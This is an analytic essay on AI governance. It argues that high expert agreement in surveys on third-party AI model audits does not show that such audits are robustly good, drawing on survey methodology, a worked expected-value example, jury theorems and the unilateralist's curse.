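# Why broad expert endorsement does not establish that an AI intervention is robustly good

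## What is being claimed when an intervention is called robustly good

In the spring of 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked leading specialists what "AGI labs" should do to reduce risk. These are companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, report that 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with one of the survey's fifty statements, "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." This is probably the best-known finding about what AI experts want.

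A third-party audit is an examination of an AI model, or of the company that developed it, by an outside body. People disagree about what else an audit requires, but support for the general idea has lasted. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published proposals under which outsiders would scrutinise the most advanced models before release. To call audits robustly good is to claim that they will do good whatever turns out to be true about AI. That is a much larger claim than the one the experts endorsed, though their wide agreement can make it seem justified.

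### The terms

An intervention here is something people do to reduce AI risk, such as a law, a company practice or a research programme. Its sign is positive if its overall effect is good compared with what would have happened without it, and negative if that effect is bad. An endorsement is an expert's stated agreement that something should be done. An intervention is robustly good if its sign is positive under every assumption about AI that is still plausible, not only the most likely one.

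In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom advised people worried about AI to prefer work of robustly positive value, which *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group summary of that chapter, describes as "good in many scenarios, and on many moral views". The definition above is stricter, since it requires an intervention to be good in every plausible scenario. This is appropriate because a person who calls audits a safe bet means that no remaining plausible scenario would make them a mistake. Bostrom also used the term "crucial consideration" for an idea that could substantially change people's views, for instance by changing whether an important intervention seems good or bad. If an intervention is robustly good, no plausible crucial consideration would overturn that judgment.

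Under this definition, whether an intervention is robustly good depends heavily on which scenarios count as plausible. Almost nothing qualifies if every imaginable scenario counts, while almost everything does if the only scenarios that count are those the speaker already believes. So anyone who calls an intervention robustly good should list the assumptions they varied and explain why they left others out.

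### Three claims that sound alike

"Audits are a good idea" can mean that most experts favour audits, that audits are good on our best guess, or that audits are good under every plausible assumption. The first is a claim about experts, while the other two are about audits. The second depends on weighting the possible outcomes by how likely they seem. The third uses no weighting, so one plausible scenario with a bad outcome is enough to make it false. People easily slide from one claim to the next, partly because the same sentence can express all three.

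Suppose a hypothetical law requires an outside audit before any powerful model is released, and experts see three possible outcomes. Auditors may find faults that the companies then repair. They may find little, so the gain is some extra knowledge. Or they may pass a model they lack the means to judge, and the pass may reassure the government and customers, so a company releases a dangerous system it would otherwise have held back. The payoffs are in arbitrary units of benefit to the world.

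| Scenario | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found and repaired | 0.7 | +10 | +7 |
| Little found | 0.2 | +5 | +1 |
| False reassurance | 0.1 | −40 | −4 |
| Expected value | | | +4 |

Everyone who accepts these figures and wants the best expected result will endorse the law, and on those terms they will be right. A survey of a hundred such people would find 100% agreement. But they all also see a one-in-ten chance of a scenario in which the law does serious harm, so it is not robustly good, and all hundred would say so if asked.

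Experts could also agree on the law while disagreeing considerably about the danger. If the two favourable scenarios stay in their proportion of seven to two, the expected value is positive as long as the probability of false reassurance is below 2/11, or about 18%. An expert who puts that probability at 5% and one who puts it at 15% would therefore give the same answer to the survey. If the true figure were 20% but all hundred experts believed it was 10%, they would unanimously favour a law with a negative expected value. Nobody can tell from the percentage who agree whether a panel sees no danger or sees a large one and accepts it.

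Audits could plausibly do more harm than good. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) supports auditing as a way to manage risk but warns that current approaches "can be actively harmful". It is most critical of internal audits, which it says easily become "safety-washing", a show of safety in place of actual safety. It argues that external audits are better but depend on credible standards, and that industry-led audits and standards undermine other efforts. Axios reports a different concern, that complicated certification rules could entrench the biggest firms, which already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff to comply, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Neither source shows that audits are harmful overall, but they make it hard to dismiss the unfavourable scenarios without an argument.

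Robustness can matter even when an intervention's expected value is positive. If people tend to overestimate the benefits of their interventions and underestimate the harms, they will overrate the ones that look good only on a particular set of estimates. A commenter on *Superintelligence 29* made this argument in reply to their own objection to Bostrom. The objection was that preferring robust projects to ones that are merely good in expectation looks like ambiguity aversion, a usually undesirable dislike of unknown odds for their own sake. The +4 above is an estimate that could be overrated in this way, because it depends on the 0.1 and the −40, the two numbers that an advocate of audits has the least experience with and the most reason to skew.

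The objection does show that an intervention can be well worth doing without being robustly good, but the difference affects how to go about it. If audits were robustly good, a legislature could require them without first settling any of the arguments about how AI will develop. If they are good only on our best guess, the legislature has reason to watch for signs of false reassurance, give auditors the means to avoid it, and leave itself a way to change the law.

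### From endorsement to robustness

Someone who reasons from "98% of experts agree" to "audits are robustly good" relies on five things, usually without stating them.

1. The experts mean the same thing. The 2023 statement left open who would do the auditing, with what powers, and what would follow from a bad result. It also gave no date, and Schuett and colleagues allow that some respondents may have read it as "now" and others as "as we approach AGI". The company heads whom Axios describes agree on outside testing in the same loose way. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a release at once, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded body that would begin with voluntary reviews, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum, led by the United States, that certifies countries and companies. Those are different interventions and may differ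 in sign. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, make the general point that people who strongly agree on the importance of regulating AI sometimes disagree about "when and how".

2. They say what they think. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that makes the respondent look good, and few people who work on AI risk would enjoy coming out against outside scrutiny. The 2023 respondents answered anonymously, which should weaken the pressure but may not remove it.

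3. Their judgments are competent and independent. Independence is the degree to which experts reach their judgments by separate routes, so that one's error does not predict another's. If most of them hold a shared assumption, say that outside testers can recognise a dangerous model when they see one, then fifty endorsements fail together if it is false. Competence is in question too, because there was little experience to draw on. Schuett and colleagues took the audit statement from what companies were planning to do, and not from what they already did. A respondent who agreed with it was for the most part making a forecast.

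4. They judged effects and not intentions. "Companies should commission audits" can express a view about what a responsible company owes the public, and a person can hold that view without any opinion on whether audits work. The respondents could only mark how far they agreed, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the reasons behind the answers.

5. They considered the unfavourable scenarios and found the intervention good there as well. Both halves are necessary. The hundred experts in the invented case did consider false reassurance, priced it at −40, and endorsed the law anyway.

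Seeking agreement can work against that last condition. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should build expert consensus much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. But he also passes on a criticism that the panel's reports tend to concentrate on expected outcomes with numerical estimates, because people can agree on those, and that this focus may "downplay more extreme possibilities". He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A statement that nearly everyone can accept may well leave those risks out.

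Any of the five claims can fail while the rest hold. A reader who is 80% sure of each, and who treats them as independent, should give only about a 33% chance that all five are true (0.8^5). This is the probability that the survey result by itself establishes that audits are robustly good. Audits could also be robustly good for reasons that no survey covers, so the probability that they are may be higher. An advocate who only wants to show that audits are good on the best guess has an easier task, because the experts need only have weighed the unfavourable scenarios, without necessarily finding audits good in them.

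### Who draws the inference, and who does not

Advocates often treat agreement as a reason to act. *The Elite Eight* (March 2025), from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, listed eight proposals on AI risk under the heading of "broad stakeholder support". The first was that independent experts should evaluate every new model above a certain level of capability before deployment. It introduced the eight as "both impactful and feasible given the stakeholder support", which treats support as evidence of both qualities. Support is good evidence that a proposal is feasible, since fewer people will fight it, but whether it is evidence of impact is a separate question. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued similarly in July 2026 when he praised Hassabis's plan. Axios quotes him as saying that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" that third parties should test AI systems,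 and he went straight on to using those tests to develop standards that feed into policy. Neither Clark nor the Center for AI Policy mentions a scenario in which testing does harm. But neither uses the word "robust", so it would be unfair to attribute to them the full inference from agreement to robustness.

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, claimed less than others have since read into it. They use the phrase "best practices". They suspect that the abstract wording of the statements raised agreement, and they call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because it shows which practices others can now make concrete. They write that the "why", "how" and "when" are "still very much up for debate". *New Survey*, their shorter account for a general audience, says that future work needs to "figure out the details".

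Schuett and colleagues do take one step towards the stronger reading. They suggest that regulators could use the findings to decide which provisions to write into law, such as requirements to audit powerful systems before deployment. This suggestion rests on a simple model of how practices become law: companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators codify the standards. The survey was meant to help best practices emerge. In that model, though, evidence about a practice's effects would have to come mainly from the companies' experiments, and there had been few experiments with third-party audits by 2023. Expert agreement could then carry a practice into law before anyone knew whether it did more good than harm. Schuett and colleagues note that the stages often overlap in reality, which makes this more likely.

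Other researchers have deliberately kept endorsement and proof apart. In October and November 2022, a few months before the audit survey, Rethink Priorities asked people knowledgeable about AI governance how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, and received 107 responses. In its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, it presents the answers as something that could help people assess the goals, and names "limited strategic clarity" as a key bottleneck for the field. Bommasani defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts that rests on rigorous evidence accumulated over time, which would exclude most survey results. He knows of no established process that produces such a consensus on AI policy.

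People who do claim that an intervention is robust tend to argue for it directly. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the policy analyst Dean Ball for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, summarises Ball as favouring "robust" interventions that "we're unlikely to regret". Ball argues that many measures against catastrophic risk also make products more reliable and reduce existing harms, so they are useful on more than one view of the future. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) defends "win-win policy proposals" which, it contends, would reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. A critic can challenge such arguments by naming a plausible scenario in which the benefit disappears or the downside turns out to be large.

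The most careful of these labels may be "low-regret", from *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues. The recommendations followed a report by the Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, assessing a July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI companies who wanted the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research. The Institute judged some preparatory action warranted "despite substantial uncertainty" about how much faster AI would advance and what risks would follow, so it did not treat the signatures as settling the matter. Low regret is a weaker property than robust goodness because it allows a small loss in some scenarios. If false reassurance in the invented case caused a loss of 1 unit instead of 40, the audit law would have an expected value of +7.9 and would count as low-regret, but its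 value would still be negative in one of the three scenarios.

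## What surveys of AI experts asked and what they found

The argument that audits are robustly good because experts agree starts with survey results, so it matters what the experts read before answering and what they assumed. Three studies supply most of the evidence. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked specialists what AGI labs should do. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked another group whether particular measures would reduce particular risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked a much larger panel about the risks themselves.

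The two earlier studies are dated, though people still cite them for what experts thought at the time. The 2023 respondents answered a few weeks after the release of GPT-4, and the 2024 respondents had models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 in mind. None of the three teams asked whether a measure would do good if the assumptions supporting it turned out to be false.

| | Schuett and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
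|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of survey | April–May 2023 | August 2024 | September–November 2025 |
| Respondents | 51 of 92 invited | 76 of 303 invited | 272, through several channels |
| Question | Should AGI labs do this? | Would this reduce four kinds of risk? | How severe is each of 24 risks, who is vulnerable and who is responsible? |
| Assumption respondents had to make | None | The measure is legally required, well executed and competently overseen | In one of two scenarios, people make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts |
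| Result for third-party audits | 98% agreed | 62–87% agreed, depending on the risk | Not asked |

### Fifty statements in eleven minutes

Respondents to the 2023 survey read short definitions of terms such as "AGI labs", then rated their agreement with fifty statements on a five-point scale, which the team scored from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They could also choose "I don't know". Thirty statements were compulsory and twenty optional. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which allows about 13 seconds per statement for all fifty, or 22 seconds for the compulsory thirty alone. Many respondents had thought about the subject for years and could quickly recognise an idea they approved of, but 22 seconds is too short to work through how a practice might go wrong.

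The audit statement, that labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models, omits almost all the details needed to put it into practice. It doesn't specify the auditor, a date, the consequences, or what the auditor would examine and with what access.

Of the 51 respondents, 43 strongly agreed with it, 7 somewhat agreed and 1 somewhat disagreed. Its mean score was 1.80, compared with 1.39 across all fifty statements. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings were disagreements. Every statement had a positive mean score, and a majority agreed with every statement except the one that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models.

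The source of the statements partly explains the broad agreement. Schuett and colleagues took them from what companies already did or had said they would do, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues, so each idea already had a supporter. For example, model audits came from a plan that OpenAI had announced, and the team could find no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. All fifty statements also recommend some form of caution, so a respondent who ticked "agree" every time would look the same as one who had considered each practice and approved of it.

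Third-party audits of a lab's governance structures, as opposed to its models, had a mean score of 1.34, and 32 of the 37 people who answered agreed with them. Schuett and colleagues suggest that this kind of audit may be less well known. The gap is larger between model audits and "inter-lab scrutiny", the statement that labs should allow researchers from other labs to scrutinise powerful models before deployment. Only 23 of 39 respondents (59%) agreed with that statement, nearly 40 percentage points below the figure for model audits, and its mean score was 0.72. Both statements call for outsiders to examine a powerful model before release, but the second specifies who the outsiders are. The comparison is not a clean test, because rival companies are an especially awkward choice of examiner and the statement was optional. Still, at least one specific form of outside examination was far less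 popular than the general idea.

The "I don't know" answers also support this. They made up 25.5% of responses to the statement on enterprise risk management and 13.7% of responses to the one on security standards, both of which named frameworks as examples. The team concluded that these examples may have been too specific. Respondents who might have accepted a general phrase apparently hesitated over a framework they had not heard of. Abstract wording is still reasonable for finding ideas that deserve more work, which was the team's stated aim.

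On 5 May 2023, three days before the survey closed, the team held an online workshop for the same 92 people, and 21 attended. The obstacles to best practices that participants mentioned included the lack of criteria for evaluating models in audits and the worry that a company's disclosures about risks could be used as evidence in lawsuits against it. Their open questions included how outsiders could scrutinise a model without exposing sensitive information, and what a robust auditing ecosystem would consist of. So members of the group that produced the 98% figure did not think anyone had yet worked out how to audit a model.

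### Who counted as an expert

No register of AI experts exists, so none of the three teams could sample them at random. All three relied largely on purposive sampling, in which researchers choose people they judge to be relevant. Schuett and colleagues picked sectors, then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and finally added individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise by publications and role, and also considered who was available and willing. They acknowledge that their list was probably biased towards people they already knew. They suggest that later surveys include safety engineers, scholars of organisations and people from aviation or nuclear power. The 2023 survey hardly included these groups, who have seen inspection regimes succeed and fail.

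Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AGI labs, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society, and a respondent could choose more than one sector. None reported working in government. Nearly half worked for the companies that auditors would examine. Mean support for model audits was 1.80 among lab staff and 1.82 in each of the other two groups, so there is no visible sign that working at a lab lowered support for audits, or raised it because staff wanted to appear responsible.

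Lab staff did agree more across the whole survey, with a mean rating of 1.54 against 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. Schuett and colleagues infer that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. Lab staff may also have recognised their own employers' practices and plans in the list. They agreed less than everyone else with some practices that would interrupt their work or give governments information about it. Their mean was 1.36 against 1.91 for pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities, and 0.55 against 1.23 for notifying a state actor before deployment. No difference on a single statement was statistically significant. The overall difference was, but the team tested it by pooling all the ratings, so a person who answered fifty statements counted fifty times. Ratings from the same person tend to be correlated, so pooling them makes the difference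 look more certain than it is.

Even if all 41 people who did not reply to the 2023 survey had opposed audits, 50 of the 92 invited, or 54%, would still have supported them. No similar calculation is possible for people who were not invited.

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, asked two evaluators to assess the 2023 paper "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance". *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both rated the paper highly and thought it valuable for policy. *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) describes two main limitations. Safety-minded people may be over-represented, and it is hard to infer from abstract agreement what would happen in practice. This evaluator also asked whether respondents would still support third-party audits that significantly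 delayed product releases. The second evaluator, who had a minor conflict of interest, objected that some of the statements lab staff agreed with came from their own labs. This evaluator wanted explicit rules for which statements to include, and noted that agreement with a practice could mean many different things.

Schuett and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this in the paper, including the biased invitation list and the unknown reasons behind the answers. The question about delay raises a further problem, because the team never asked respondents what they would give up to have audits. Even a careful reader can overstate how broad the support was. The abstract of the first evaluation describes support across "AGI labs, governments, and civil society", although no respondent reported working in government.

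Uuk and colleagues invited 303 people, whom they found through key papers, peer recommendations and their own professional networks. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. Of those invited, 25% replied, and another 29 people began the survey but did not finish. Industry made up 17.2% of those invited but 7.9% of those who replied, while academics and non-profit staff together made up 80% of those who replied. The team acknowledges that the answers may lean towards caution and that the respondents may lack the practical knowledge of people who would have to carry out the measures.

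Saeri and colleagues recruited more widely. Besides sending direct invitations, they let participants nominate colleagues and let people volunteer through a public form. Every participant needed either two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts.

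The three samples also overlap. Anthony Barrett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Iason Gabriel are named as respondents in both 2023 and 2024. At least eight of the named 2024 respondents are also listed as authors of the 2026 study, and many of its authors sat on its panel. The true overlap may be larger, because 18 respondents in 2023 and 19 in 2024 did not agree to have their names published. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both earlier surveys, and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who co-managed the Unjournal's evaluation of the 2023 survey, was a respondent in 2024. This overlap is normal in a small field and is not misconduct, but it means that a later survey's agreement with an earlier one adds less evidence than agreement from a separate group of experts would. How much less depends on how correlated the experts' judgments are, which is discussed in the next section.

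### Whether audits would work if everything around them worked

Uuk and colleagues asked about effects, whereas "should" can express a view about duty. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would "effectively reduce" four kinds of risk drawn from the EU AI Act: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; and harmful bias and discrimination. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together. As in 2023, the list favoured ideas that already had support, because the team looked for measures that could plausibly lower risk and that experts had already recommended for similar risks. The team cut an initial list of 37 measures to 27 after a workshop with 15 specialists.

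Respondents had more information than in 2023. The survey described a third-party audit as an external assessment, before deployment, that would provide a judgement on a model's safety or an input to one. The auditors could be governments or independent third parties. They would have access to a fine-tuning API, which lets outsiders retrain a model on their own data without seeing its internals, or to "further appropriate technical means". This description partly specified what auditors may see and use, but not what standard a model would have to meet or what would happen if it fell short. At the earlier workshop, one participant had written that audits are powerful only if someone defines acceptable risk and models that fail cannot be deployed.

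Between 62% and 87% of respondents agreed that audits would effectively reduce risk, depending on which of the four risks they were considering. Almost two-thirds put audits among their ten preferred measures. Incident reporting (70–91%) and risk assessments before deployment (70–86%) were also among the best-rated measures.

These figures are 11 to 36 percentage points below the 98% of 2023. The different questions do not necessarily explain the whole gap, because the respondents, scales and dates also differed. Still, the gap is what one would expect if some experts think that companies owe the public an audit but doubt that it would do much about, say, threats to democracy. If so, the 98% overstates how many experts expect audits to work.

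The lower figures also favor audits, because Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that every measure was "legally required, well-executed, and overseen by a competent regulator". They wanted to separate the value of the measures from problems of implementation. That is sensible for comparing 27 measures, but it is a serious problem for judging whether audits are robustly good. In the invented audit law of the previous section, harm came from auditors who passed a model they lacked the means to judge. Such an audit is not well executed, so a respondent who followed the instruction would have had to leave it out. Without that scenario, the law's expected value rises from +4 to about +8.9 (8 ÷ 0.9), and the law would appear robustly good because it does good in both remaining scenarios.

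The team also reports that 98% of experts thought audits technically feasible, but this figure counts everyone who did not mark audits "not feasible". Respondents could choose that option if they thought the science behind a measure was too immature. Only 24 of the 76 respondents wrote anything about feasibility, for any measure.

The written comments are more informative than the percentages. Several experts said that no standard evaluation methods exist for many risks, that audits could be flawed or biased, and that tests before deployment may not predict what happens afterwards. Some stressed that auditors must be independent and expert. Several preferred independent specialists to governments, which they thought might lack the expertise. Experts also commented that audits could be burdensome and slow innovation, and that they suit well-defined risks better than gradual or diffuse ones.

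Respondents criticised related measures more harshly. Several experts feared that having outside firms assess how a company tests for dangerous capabilities would lead to conflicts of interest or "rubber stamps", and several questioned whether the firms had the expertise, especially on chemical and biological risks. Some worried that risk assessments before a model's development could be "security theatre", and several thought companies might use them to justify training a potentially dangerous model. Another concern was that releasing a model in stages could give false assurance if the early stages missed a major risk.

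So some experts raised false reassurance unprompted, about measures closely related to audits. The published comments do not show how many, because Uuk and colleagues condensed about 120 pages of answers into summaries that use words such as "several" and "some". They used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to help spot patterns and shorten the text, and people then checked the results. "Several" could mean four respondents or fifteen, so readers can't tell whether a quarter of the panel shared a concern, which would matter a great deal, or only a few people raised it.

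David Manheim's case shows how the two kinds of answer can differ. He co-wrote the warning, described in the previous section, that current approaches to auditing can do active harm, and he is listed as a respondent in the 2024 study. His individual ratings are not public, but he could have rated audits as highly effective without contradicting himself, because respondents were asked to assume good execution and his paper is about what happens without it.

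Uuk and colleagues write that experts who agree a measure is effective do not necessarily support adopting it. They also write that they did not fully consider costs or wider implications, and that the survey may have overestimated the practical impact of some measures. Several participants told them that the measures' effectiveness depended on significant "ifs".

### Agreement about the dangers

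The 2026 study covers a different subject and uses a different method, Delphi, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, participants see how the others answered and why, and may change their answers. The aim is to clear up disagreement that comes only from misread definitions or hasty reasoning, and to keep status and seniority from deciding the outcome. Saeri and colleagues collected ratings and reasons in September 2025, showed participants the spread of answers and the unsigned reasons in October, and did so again in November. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

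This addresses a weakness of the 2023 survey, which did not establish why respondents agreed with its statements. It may also introduce a new weakness, because some participants may move towards the majority's answer without a good reason once they see it.

Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For severity, they divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carried on as before, and once assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. Under the first assumption, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Under the second, the average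 was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

For dangerous capabilities, meaning AI abilities that could cause mass harm, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, the average probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% in the first scenario to about 12% in the second. This drop does not show that safety measures work, because the second scenario already assumed that the efforts were cost-effective, much as the 2024 instruction assumed good execution. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short and acknowledge that participants may have imagined different packages of policies, for example with or without mandatory audits, so the results can't be used to estimate the effect of any single measure. They also state that they did not ask which measures would work or examine costs or side effects.

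The study does show where experts disagree. Typical estimates of severity clustered around "substantial" harm, but participants disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. They differed most on risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. They agreed about who was vulnerable much more at the extremes of the scale than in the middle, reaching consensus on 81% of the ratings of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those of "moderately vulnerable". When participants each chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, no more than 27% chose any one risk.

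Experts can therefore be almost unanimous about audits and still disagree about the disasters that audits are meant to prevent. The two surveys had mostly different respondents and were more than two years apart, so they do not prove that the 2023 respondents were divided in this way. But they make it unwise to assume that experts agree on a practice because they share a view of the risk.

Saeri and colleagues also set a stricter test of consensus than a percentage in favour. For their ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, at least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% had to fall exactly on it. Fewer than twenty of the fifty statements in the 2023 response table pass that test, although all but one had majority support. Model audits pass easily, with 43 of 51 respondents choosing the median answer, "strongly agree". Governance audits fail, because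 only 15 of the 35 respondents who gave an opinion chose the median answer, "somewhat agree". This counts in favour of model audits, since agreement on them was strong as well as broad, but support for many of the other practices was much weaker.

For future work, Saeri and colleagues propose a Delphi study in which experts would rate how effective each measure would be and how tractable each risk is, so that decision-makers could weigh costs against benefits. Where disagreement persists, they suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree do joint research that could settle the dispute. They also want to repeat the questions over time to see how expert judgment changes as AI systems change.

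### What answers like these can settle

Surveys like the 2023 one are useful for ranking proposals. In that survey, model audits had strong support, including from nearly all the respondents who worked at the companies concerned, while scrutiny by rival labs had much less. A government could reasonably use that ranking to decide which proposal to develop first. Support for a proposal is also some evidence about its effects, since people such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who answered the 2023 survey, are unlikely to favour a practice they expect to backfire. In the 2024 survey, most respondents also expected well-run audits to reduce each of the four risks.

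To judge whether audits are robustly good, readers would need to know which version of an audit each expert had in mind, how likely the expert thought it was to go badly, and what would happen if it did. Asking more experts the same questions would not provide this information. If 5,000 experts had agreed with the 2023 statement instead of 50, readers would be surer of how popular the phrase was among experts but would know no more about when an audit does harm.

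Different questions might better show whether experts consider an intervention robustly good. Saeri and colleagues had participants spread 100 points over outcomes of different severity, and a survey team could do the same for a single audit law. The team would specify who audits, what access they get, what standard applies and what the penalty is, without asking anyone to assume good execution. Experts would divide their points among outcomes from "much worse than having no law" to "much better", and give reasons. If nearly everyone put 10 points on the worst outcomes, the panel could still favour the law, but readers would see that the experts did not consider it robustly good. If hardly anyone put that many points there, even after reading the worries that respondents wrote down in 2024, that would be evidence of robustness, though the experts could still share the same mistake.

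A survey that described each measure in full could cover only a few. Rating 27 measures against four risks in the 2024 survey was so demanding that 29 people gave up partway through. Judging one fully described audit law might take each expert as long as the median respondent to the 2023 survey spent on all fifty statements, and the answers would apply only to that version of the law.

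## Theory: when agreement among experts is evidence

In the 2023 survey, 50 of 51 specialists favoured third-party audits. The weight an undecided reader should give this result depends on how the 50 came to agree. Their agreement is close to proof if each reached the view separately and is usually right about such things, but if they all took it from one source, their agreement is no stronger evidence than that source alone.

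### The case for trusting agreement

The optimistic case goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 published the first jury theorem, a mathematical result about how often groups make correct decisions. He imagined a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every member is equally likely to be right, that each is more likely to be right than wrong, and that whether one member is right tells us nothing about whether another is. Under those conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach the correct majority decision, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann compare the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Jury Theorems* (2021).

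If each member of a group is independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 92% in a group of eleven, and about 99.9% in a group of 51. But if each member is right only 30% of the time, the majority in a group of 51 is wrong about 99.9% of the time.

A lopsided vote is stronger evidence than a bare majority. If each of 51 independent judges is right 70% of the time, whether the proposal is good or bad, then each judge is 7/3 times as likely to endorse a good proposal as a bad one. Each endorsement therefore multiplies the odds that the proposal is good by 7/3, and each rejection divides them by 7/3. Fifty endorsements and one rejection multiply the odds by (7/3)^49, or about 10^18. A reader who initially gave audits a one-in-a-billion chance of being good would end up at odds of about a billion to one in favour.

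This confidence applies only to the proposition the judges voted on, and that proposition must be one they can be right or wrong about. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that an ambiguous question has an ambiguous standard of correctness. What companies "should" do is a matter of fact only if the voters share a view of what "should" requires. If the judges vote on whether audits are good on their best guess, the confidence does not extend to whether audits are robustly good.

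People who cannot assess the arguments themselves have a further reason to look at agreement. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The novice can listen to how they argue, count the other experts on each side, check credentials, look for bias, and examine track records. He is wary of counting, but allows that it may be justified when almost all the other experts agree with one of the two and the novice can expect each of them to be somewhat reliable and partly independent. A legislator deciding about audits is often in the novice's position. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, adds that nearly everyone should accept other people's opinions as some evidence when they have nothing else to go on, as with a reliable meteorologist's forecast of rain.

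Wide support can also protect against one party's mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases where any one of several parties can take a step that affects everyone. All want the common good, but each has a rough estimate of the step's value, so the most optimistic party decides for the rest. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a grazier who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", did so in 1859, and they became the country's most hated pest.

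In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, each party's estimate of a step's value equals the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single party will mistake the step for a good one about 16% of the time. With five parties, the chance that at least one makes this mistake and goes ahead is about 58%. If the five hold a majority vote and keep to the result, the chance that the step goes ahead falls to about 3%. Bostrom and colleagues call the problem the unilateralist's curse. Their remedy, the principle of conformity, is that each party should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. It could do this by sharing information, demanding a higher estimated value before it acts, or deferring to a vote, a law or an established custom.

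On this argument, a company or government that wants to reduce AI risk should prefer a practice that 98% of specialists support to one that only its own staff favour, but it need not wait for unanimity. If each of five parties can block a step, the curse works in reverse, and a step with a true value of +1 is blocked 58% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle, since mavericks and dissidents started much of what people now regard as progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his peers with access to them presumably disapproved. They suggest that successful acts of defiance may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly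 Good*, an online reply, uses their concession against them.

Two of their caveats matter more for audits. Their argument relies on errors that differ between parties, and they say that majority voting reduces a shared bias only if individual biases are at least partly independent. They also observe that people who judge an initiative to be bad may never acquire the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who could act may lean towards approval. A survey of AI governance specialists may lean the same way, because someone who thinks outside scrutiny of AI companies is pointless has little reason to build a career on it.

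### What a shared assumption does to the numbers

Experts can make the same mistake without speaking to one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn against treating votes as independent just because no voter influenced another. Voters may have seen the same evidence and learned the same concepts and methods, and these common causes tend to make them right or wrong together. An anonymous questionnaire makes it hard for respondents to copy one another, but it doesn't remove the influence of what they have all read.

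Suppose that all 51 specialists assume that outside testers can recognise a dangerous model, and that this assumption would lead them all to endorse audits whether or not it is true. Their endorsements are then just as likely if the assumption is false as if it is true, so even all 51 together should not change a reader's odds that it is true. If audits would do harm where the assumption is false, the survey provides no evidence against that harm, and calling audits robustly good requires ruling it out.

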